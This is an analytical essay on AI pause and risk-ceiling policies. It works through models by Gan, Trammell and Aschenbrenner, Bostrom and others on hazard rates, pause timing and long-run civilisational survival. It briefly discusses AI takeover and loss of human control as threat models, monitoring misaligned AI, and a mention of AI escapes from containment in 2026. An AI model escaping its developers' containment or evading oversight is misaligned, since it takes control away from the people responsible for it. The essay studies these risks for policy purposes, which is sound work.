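Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much safety a company gains by slowing down under a regulator who makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the hazard rate of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival does not overtake the company.

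The model has these parts:

- A company divides its compute among serving customers, making AI more capable and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.
- Capability, *F*, rises from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months.
- Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which also protects later models.
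- The hazard rate is [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*), where *h* is the state risk of having a model of that capability, *k* is the step risk of advancing further, and speed is the rate at which *F* rises.

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, and catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. To bring the state risk down to the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, safety research has to cut it by a factor of about 57, which requires *S* to reach ln 57, or 4.05. If the company used all its compute for safety, *S* would grow by at most 0.236 a month, so this would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in all, which looks like enough.

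But nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same knowledge would take at least 34 months to acquire, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Gan calculates that no policy would let the regulator keep both if productivity is below 57 per cent of the assumed value.

The policy Gan studies most closely is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the company uses all its compute for safety research. By then it has four times as much compute, so the development it had originally planned takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed under Gan's main assumptions.

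Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. They would get no service for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without public money. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent over five years. They would still lose about half the value of the first two years, and the risk would again be 8 per cent.

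Most of the important inputs behind these percentages, including the 75 per cent risk and the 18 months, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than data. Gan worked out the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 per cent. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. If these lower estimates are right, there is much less risk for a delay to remove.

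The calculation is more useful for showing that a regulator needs to find out how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic want limits that depend on progress in safety, but no one has measured this effect.

### When a pause helps and when it harms

During a pause, safety researchers learn things that protect later models, but people remain exposed to the model they already have. If *m* is the safety knowledge gained each month, *A* the total hazard still ahead and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still, a short pause reduces total hazard by about

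*m* × *A* − *w*

for each month it lasts. This assumes that development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done.

At the start of Gan's 18 months, the net benefit of a month's pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a pause is well worthwhile. Over time, the existing model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so after about month 16 the result is negative and a pause does more harm than good. Three-quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months, so it is risky to wait for clear signs of danger before pausing.

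Waiting a little before pausing has some merit. Amodei thinks that researchers learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well, and they might learn more from stronger ones. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the start is no longer useful by the end. In that case, the best time to begin a year's pause is just after month nine, but this only reduces the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at once.

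Compute overhang can either reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. Under the policy of learning first, the extra chips that accumulate during the year make later development much faster. Gan finds that even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk by almost 5 percentage points, because the company would then pass more quickly through the levels at which each month is dangerous. If the pause began after about month 13, it would increase the risk.

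That benefit depends on each advance being equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. In practice, a company that rushed would have less time to test each model, which is why fast progress is the usual worry about overhang. If speed made each step much riskier, the benefit could disappear.

Gan's two promises are fixed in advance, but regulators could instead adjust the speed of development as they learn. According to Gan, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo showed in 2026 that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how a technology's dangers will come to light. OpenAI's evolving limits follow a similar idea. But Gan analyses a different kind of uncertainty, in which the regulator knows the danger but not how well research will reduce it. The speed-limit result therefore does not show that an adaptive rule could keep both of Gan's promises.

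### A slower approach or a place to stop

Neither company wants to stay in an intermediate state. Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. In Gan's model, too, machines that outdo top experts are delayed by a year but still arrive.

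A moving ceiling could become a long halt without anyone intending it. One version of the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the research made no progress, the ceiling would never rise. OpenAI accepts this possibility in principle, since it says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

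The deadline prevents that outcome, because a regulator who fears being overtaken will allow only so much delay and has to loosen the ceiling when the time runs out. OpenAI mentions no deadline, but Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first could easily have the same effect. A moving ceiling can keep a civilisation in an intermediate state only if its government cares more about keeping the ceiling than keeping its lead, or if its rivals accept the same ceiling.

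The height of the ceiling matters too. Sotala and Yampolskiy's "capped intelligence" would hold machines at roughly the human level, while OpenAI would let them go some way beyond it. If a company ran millions of copies of a machine only a little smarter than people, they could still drive research faster than people could follow. Limiting how smart each model is would not by itself prevent that, so Amodei's waiting period would help.

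It is also unclear whether people would remain in charge below the ceiling. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that they could keep control through monitoring and use aligned AI to hold misaligned AI in check. The blogger thezvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. thezvi concludes that the only way to avoid handing power to AI, without doing something at least as bad, is not to build superintelligence.

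That disagreement is partly about whether superintelligence can be made safe at all. Amodei argues that careful choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Amodei is wrong, a ceiling tied to current safety tests could rise because the tests were easy to pass, and the delay would achieve little.

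### Limits without numbers or inspectors

Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would check it. These omissions make the proposal easy to endorse, because no company yet knows whether it would have to stop. OpenAI's perplexity scores come from its private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Evaluators inside each company could reduce this problem by running the same secret test on every company's models.

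Amodei's speed limit would be harder to check. He models it on the Cold War SALT agreements, which limited the superpowers' missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replies that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. By the same reasoning, a speed limit between rival countries would need inspectors inside the data centres. Evaluators with an employee's access could inspect American companies, but China would have to admit them too.

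He also asks the United States to slow down while tightening its controls on chips for China, which will make China harder to persuade. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the first essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

Some critics suspect that large companies want rules that would burden smaller competitors. That is possible, since the companies would help write the standards. It is a reason to put the standards under public control, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary. Amodei himself says voluntary action is not enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that a single company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public.

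Turning the idea into law has been slow even at Anthropic. A draft federal bill that the company showed to a few congressional offices in the autumn did not include everything it wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. The November essay gave lawmakers the length of the waiting period in days, but no capability level at which a company would have to stop.

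## Whether a civilisation that stopped would survive its other dangers

If one of these limits held and nobody built superintelligence for centuries, people would still have nuclear weapons and the knowledge to engineer diseases, and the climate would still be warming. Any of these could bring down the civilisation, so a limit on AI is not enough to make an intermediate state last.

### How a small yearly danger adds up

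If the hazard rate is a constant *h* each year, the chance of surviving *T* years is about e^(−*hT*):

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent | Practically zero |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

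A civilisation that faces the same risk of catastrophe every year will eventually suffer one, however small the risk. To have a chance of lasting indefinitely, it has to keep reducing the risk, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, the total over the whole future is 0.144, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.144), or 87 per cent.

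The rate might instead halve in the first century but then fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/(100 + *t*) after *t* years. The chance of survival would then be 79 per cent after 1,000 years and 63 per cent after 10,000, and it would keep falling towards zero. A civilisation that only wants to survive another thousand years does not need the rate to keep falling, since a steady 0.01 per cent a year would give it a 90 per cent chance.

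An intermediate state can end through a catastrophe or because somebody breaks the limit, and the two rates add. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent for catastrophe and 0.5 per cent for the collapse of the limit, the state has a 55 per cent chance of lasting a century, and the collapse of the limit is what ends it five times out of six. With these numbers, better inspections would prolong the state more than better vaccines would.

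Nobody knows the rate of catastrophe. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) collects some estimates. The philosopher John Leslie gave a 30 per cent chance that humanity would die out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees put its chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50 per cent. As constant yearly rates, these are about 0.07 and 0.7 per cent, a tenfold difference. Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it. He also thinks the worst dangers of this century come from technologies not yet developed. If so, a civilisation that really stopped would face a lower rate.

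### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four patterns:

- extinction, in which the species dies out without a successor
- recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps falling and recovering
- a plateau, in which technology levels off before it fundamentally changes human life
- posthumanity, in which technology does change human life fundamentally, for example by giving people enormously long lives or letting them exist as software

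A singularity would be an abrupt route to posthumanity, but slow growth could lead there too.

Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could go on for ever. Its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone, and would have to be something no civilisation could learn to overcome. If each cycle had a 10 per cent chance of ending the pattern, there would be only a 12 per cent chance of it lasting 20 cycles. Even one collapse would be a problem for a limit on AI, because although it might destroy the chip factories, it would also destroy the inspectorate, and the people who rebuilt civilisation would have to agree on the limit again.

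The plateau most closely resembles an intermediate state, for which Bostrom considers three possible reasons. The laws of nature do not seem to rule out a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would only delay it, provided people could solve the problems one at a time. A barrier would have to block all of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to stop progress altogether.

The remaining possibility is that people decide to stop. They would have to want this strongly enough, enforce it on every country and underground group, and keep anyone from overturning it for tens of thousands of years. They would also have to do this without tools such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, because those might transform human life as much as the technologies they gave up.

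Bostrom makes a claim similar to Vinge's "it will", but without a timetable. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He allows that there may be exceptions, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Japan, for example, could build nuclear weapons and has chosen not to.

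These are good reasons to doubt a plateau of 50,000 years, but much weaker reasons to doubt a halt of 300 years. They also apply to a broader halt than a ban on superintelligence alone. A civilisation with only that ban would have to block one route to becoming posthuman instead of all of them. It could still cure ageing, and might become posthuman in Bostrom's sense without a machine-made singularity.

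Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable government with great powers of surveillance might keep society from changing. This is close to the permanent totalitarianism Caplan feared, so the most durable intermediate state could be one in which hardly anyone would want to live.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

In 1993 Vinge imagined that a world without a singularity would seem like a golden age. He was less cheerful in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), which supposed that programmers never learn to make good use of more powerful hardware. Huge software projects fail, demand for better chips falls, and hardware stops improving even though it faces no physical barrier. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic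 future.

Vinge described three ways things could go from there. In "A Return to MADness", states again rely on mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation. He thought people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when tens of thousands of weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any political decision. Environmental stress could make a new stand-off worse.

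In "The Golden Age", the population shrinks peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living and people live much longer. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, because huge disasters happen sooner or later even with the best planning. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age, though he admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep such collapses would be or how long recovery would take.

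Vinge's main remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Humanity has only one civilisation to observe, so it cannot learn which risks are deadly by watching others take them. Many separate settlements could compare their experience, much as doctors learn about diet by following thousands of people for decades. He wanted launch costs, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, to fall at least tenfold. He accepted that cheap access to space would itself come close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

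Space settlements would create a further problem for a civilisation that limits AI, because people who could survive without Earth could also refuse its inspectors. No foreign fleet can arrive to challenge a worldwide limit, as one did in Tokugawa Japan, but independent settlements would remove that advantage.

Vinge also favoured research into longer lives, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would care more about what happened then. Longer lives could also help a limit last, since some of the people who saw the original danger would still be alive to explain it.

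### Stopping at a bad moment

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could leave a civilisation stuck at a dangerous level of technology. For centuries, people might know how to engineer a plague but not how to stop one. He compared them to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays where he is.

A halt can also push people towards something worse. *safe stasis fallacy*, a forum post named after an error that the writer Lewis Anslow identified, gives nuclear power as an example. Opponents of nuclear power did not want more coal, but people still needed electricity, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal.

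### When faster progress lowers total risk

Two researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute turned this worry into a mathematical model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, represent all technology by a single number, *A*, which keeps rising. The hazard rate of a human-made catastrophe, *δ*(*A*), depends on how advanced technology is. Total risk is the hazard rate added up over the whole future, which they write as

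total risk = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (speed at which *A* rises) d*A*.

The total risk is the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time people spend at that level, summed over all levels. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−total risk).

Suppose a civilisation must pass through a stage of technology that has a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying it each year, after which the danger disappears. If the stage lasts 100 years, the civilisation has a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. If it moves twice as fast and gets through in 50 years, the chance rises to 78 per cent. If it stops partway, it still faces the same risk every year, and its chance of lasting another thousand years is less than 1 per cent.

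If the danger never fades, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, however fast progress is. In this simple version, faster progress either improves the chance that people survive for ever or leaves it unchanged. But nothing in the equation implies that the danger will fade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and add a second version in which people can pay for safety.

In that version, people consume only a fraction *x* of what their technology allows and give up the rest to reduce danger. Consumption is *A* × *x*, and the hazard rate is

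*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, with *β* > *α* > 0 and *β* > 1.

Here *δ̄* is a constant that sets the general level of danger, *α* measures how much danger better technology adds, and *β* measures how much a sacrifice reduces the danger.

Suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 2 and technology doubles. If people go on consuming the same fraction, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level, *x* halves and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^2, so it halves.

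If technology grew by 2 per cent a year and people put all the gains into safety, an annual hazard rate of 0.1 per cent would fall by about 2 per cent a year. Summed over all future years, the risk would be 0.05, which gives a 95 per cent chance of surviving for ever. That chance would be 90 per cent with 1 per cent growth and zero with no growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect people to spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Danger could therefore rise at first and later fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. Danger follows this curve only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

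The weak point is that a single planner chooses *x* for everyone. Governments built nuclear arsenals mainly because they feared one another, and would not have disarmed just because their citizens became richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and AI risk, also mentions that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift to safety. This may favour a civilisation that has stopped, because governments that could agree to ban superintelligence would probably be better than today's at agreeing on how to handle other dangers.

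### When faster progress raises total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which acceleration is disastrous. They suppose that safety measures improve at the same pace however fast technology advances, so that the hazard rate is *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)^2. If *A* grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, total risk is finite. If it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, total risk is infinite and nobody survives in the long run. Supporters of a pause in AI often similarly believe that alignment research needs time and cannot simply speed up with everything else.

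Progress may also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger "transition risk"; it is the step risk described in the introduction. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner does not change the total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from all those not yet run. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress, faster progress increases transition risk.

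In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, adds that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk at all. A simple example shows why. Let *v* be the speed of progress compared with normal, *s* the yearly state risk and *k* × *v*^2 the yearly transition risk. A stretch of technology that takes 100 years at normal speed then has a total risk of

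100 × (*s*/*v* + *k* × *v*),

which is lowest when *v* = √(*s*/*k*). If *s* is 0.1 per cent and *k* is 0.4 per cent, the best speed is half the normal one. The chance of getting through is then 67 per cent, compared with 61 per cent at normal speed and 35 per cent at a tenth of it.

The best speed is never zero because the calculation covers the whole future, and a civilisation that stops remains exposed to *s* for ever. Over a few centuries, though, stopping can be safer. If *s* is 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation that stopped would take 400 years to build up as much risk as one that crossed the stretch at the best speed.

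The same comparison works if superintelligence is one dangerous step that removes all other dangers. Gan, whose model of a ceiling borrows its accounting of risk from the January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, cites estimates of AI risk from 5 to 75 per cent. The table gives the number of years of standing still that would be as dangerous as taking the step:

| Chance that the step ends in catastrophe | If existing dangers are 0.01 per cent a year | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
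|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,050 years | 105 years | 11 years |
| 25 per cent | 2,880 years | 290 years | 29 years |
| 75 per cent | 13,900 years | 1,390 years | 140 years |

Good's claim that survival depends on building the machine early is plausible only towards the upper right of this table. The waits would be even longer if researchers used the time to make building the machine safer, or if superintelligence left some of the other dangers in place.

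The paper's case against permanent stagnation does not refute temporary pauses, although 2PM treats it as if it did. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point. The pause is worthwhile if research during those ten years reduces the danger of the next step by more than that.

### Why growth would have to slow down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology can keep growing without limit, whereas a civilisation in a very long intermediate state would have to grow slowly. Karnofsky showed why in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

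Economic value can grow without using more material, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. But it is hard to believe that people could get more value from one atom than they now get from the whole world economy.

Slow growth need not be fatal. Five centuries of growth at 2 per cent a year would make the economy about 20,000 times larger. In the worked example in which people put every gain into safety, the hazard rate would then be one 20,000th of its starting level, and people could stop growing the economy and survive for a very long time. Growth of only 0.1 per cent a year would produce about the same increase over 10,000 years, but people would face high danger for much longer.

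Politics might be harder, though. When an economy hardly grows, one group can become much richer only at another's expense, so a country that expects to gain from superintelligence would be more tempted to break the limit.

### Making the world safer without superintelligence

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. But a civilisation that bans superintelligence has not necessarily stagnated. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up all technology together. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering could reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of technology as a whole. Their warning is therefore a much stronger objection to ending industrial technology, as Kaczynski wanted, than to a narrow ban.

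Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that we don't have to choose between racing ahead with AI and letting civilisation fade out on one planet, and that people can reach an equally good future by other routes.

The risk of an asteroid impact is a poor reason to hurry to build AGI, although Sam Altman once said that people must either make AGI go well or wait for the asteroid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that all natural dangers together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. At that rate, the chance of extinction would take about 600,000 years to reach one half. Smaller impacts that could wreck civilisation are more common, but people are learning to prevent them. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

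Nuclear war is a more urgent danger, and governments have reduced it without superintelligence. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. The hazard rate has probably not fallen as much, since 12,000 warheads are enough for a catastrophe. The decline can also reverse. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

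Engineered disease is a harder problem, because biology would keep advancing under a limit that covered only AI. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, some future discovery could sharply raise the hazard rate. Better defences would help against many diseases at once. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of an airborne virus before anyone had identified it. Narrow AI systems could help design vaccines, provided governments adopted the stricter rules that Aguirre wants for expert virology systems.

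How people enforced the limit on AI would affect these dangers too. A stand-off based on threats of sabotage would add a risk of war every year. A treaty with inspections might reduce that risk, because officials who had learned to check one another's data centres could apply some of the same habits to arms control.

Bostrom gives three reasons why the hazard rate might fall steeply after a few centuries. A superintelligence might plan far better than people do, settlements in space might spread the risk, and people might already have survived every dangerous invention. A civilisation that had stopped would have no superintelligence to plan for it, and it would not have survived every dangerous invention, because it would have deliberately left one unmade. It could still build the settlements, though this would weaken the limit somewhat.

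## What is lost by stopping

If a civilisation stopped short of superintelligence and survived its other dangers, its people would still age and die, and their descendants might never have a future much grander than the present. The size of this loss depends on whether we count future generations as well as people now alive, and on how long the stop lasts.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

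Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch a superintelligence if only the interests of those now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore thinks a launch is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model assumes that:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, which means a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year.
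- A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, as it is for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.
- A failed one would kill everyone immediately.
- Every year of life is worth the same.

If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. This limit depends almost entirely on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

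People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is then in about eight months, when the risk is 18.6 per cent. Another year of research would save about 2 per cent of people from catastrophe. But 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, which is also about 2 per cent. In general, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

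(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's results include these:

| Risk today | Falls 1 per cent a year | Falls 10 per cent a year | Falls 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20 per cent | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
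| 50 per cent | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80 per cent | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The results also depend on how people value time. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If, in addition, life after the launch would be twice as good, it is best to launch at once.

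In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished but unreleased system to study. The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's model favours an early pause instead, because in it a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists. In Bostrom's, the danger from the system comes at launch, so developers can delay the release fairly safely. His advice would be bad if developers could not contain the system while studying it, and the escapes of 2026 are a reason to doubt that they could.

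Bostrom also points out that people's interests conflict. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, then by his formula somebody with 60 years left to live should want to wait four years, while somebody with eight years left should want to launch immediately, even if the risk were 50 per cent. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose.

### How a pause can backfire

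Bostrom does not treat his results as a policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some are familiar objections to bans, such as compute overhang, a slide towards totalitarian control, and work moving to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. The others include:

- People pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help.
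- Regulators add paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real dangers.
- Governments exempt national security, so AI development shifts from civilian companies to the armed forces.
- The economy shrinks, and people fight harder over what is left.
- A short halt gradually becomes a permanent ban.

A pause could become permanent without anyone planning it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom worries least about a pause in which a leading company uses its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. He thinks a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. The inspections that would make the MIRI treaty effective would therefore also make it harder to end.

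A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that several of these describe failed pauses, and so are reasons to design a pause well. The reply holds for work moving abroad, for example. But a pause that turns into a ban has lasted too long, and better enforcement would not prevent that.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Many people care about what happens after they die, and most would be appalled by an offer of 1,000 years of life that carried even a small chance of AI killing everyone. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

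Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for theirs. But this leaves out concern for people not yet born. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much that matters by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case with a 20 per cent risk, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6 per cent.

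The best delay changes so much because life expectancy hardly depends on the exact launch date. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months, the best delay, adds less than a year. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival therefore outweighs the case for hurrying, and Bostrom's short delays should not be taken as precise advice.

Other readers raised problems that a longer delay would not solve. One noted that killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years would give the same life expectancy as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would accept the first option, and the second is arguably worse because it might leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. Another reader feared that a few powerful people might use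 an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models leave out fates worse than death, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom also said in the discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks governments come closer to it than to giving all possible future people equal weight. This is a fair defence of studying the question. But the paper's conclusion drops the qualification when it calls surgery, which risks only the patient's life, "the appropriate analogy".

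### Why future generations favour a pause but not a permanent stop

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion about future generations more than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives, which sounds like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

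But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total. If the future lasts a billion years, ten million years is 1 per cent of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of never reaching that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause loses a millionth of 1 per cent of the future, and almost any improvement in safety would outweigh that loss.

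The real cost of a pause to future generations is that something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, balances these dangers. People should wait until another year of safety research improves the odds of a good launch by no more than the other dangers worsen them. This rule gives very different answers from Bostrom's when the AI risk again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year:

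| What people want to maximise | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 8 months | 19 per cent |
| Humanity's chance of survival, if other dangers are 0.1 per cent a year | 29 years | 0.9 per cent |
| The same, if other dangers are 0.01 per cent a year | 51 years | 0.09 per cent |

All three delays are temporary. A permanent stop is different because Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Anyone who accepts this should worry a great deal that a pause might become permanent. Suppose that launching now has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a good future, and that a pause would raise this to 85 per cent if it ends. If a permanent stop would lose nearly everything, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 6 per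 cent.

That calculation assumes that people need superintelligence to have a great future. *Astronomical Waste* is about settling the stars, and people might do that without it. If it took them 100,000 years longer, they would lose only 0.01 per cent of a billion-year future. People would then lose very little by banning superintelligence permanently, provided that civilisation survived the extra time. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

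Some people also deny that the trillions of missing lives are a loss, because they think nothing is lost when possible people never exist. On their view, a permanent stop harms only people who live under it and would have been better off without it. The case for a pause is more robust, because it requires only some concern for humanity's survival.

### How much danger growth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much danger that could justify. He assumes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year it runs. He also assumes that people can stop it at any time and keep what they have gained.

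A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid danger. Yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. The 1 per cent risk from running the AI for another year is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should let it run. Safety matters more to people as they get richer, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

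How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 per cent |
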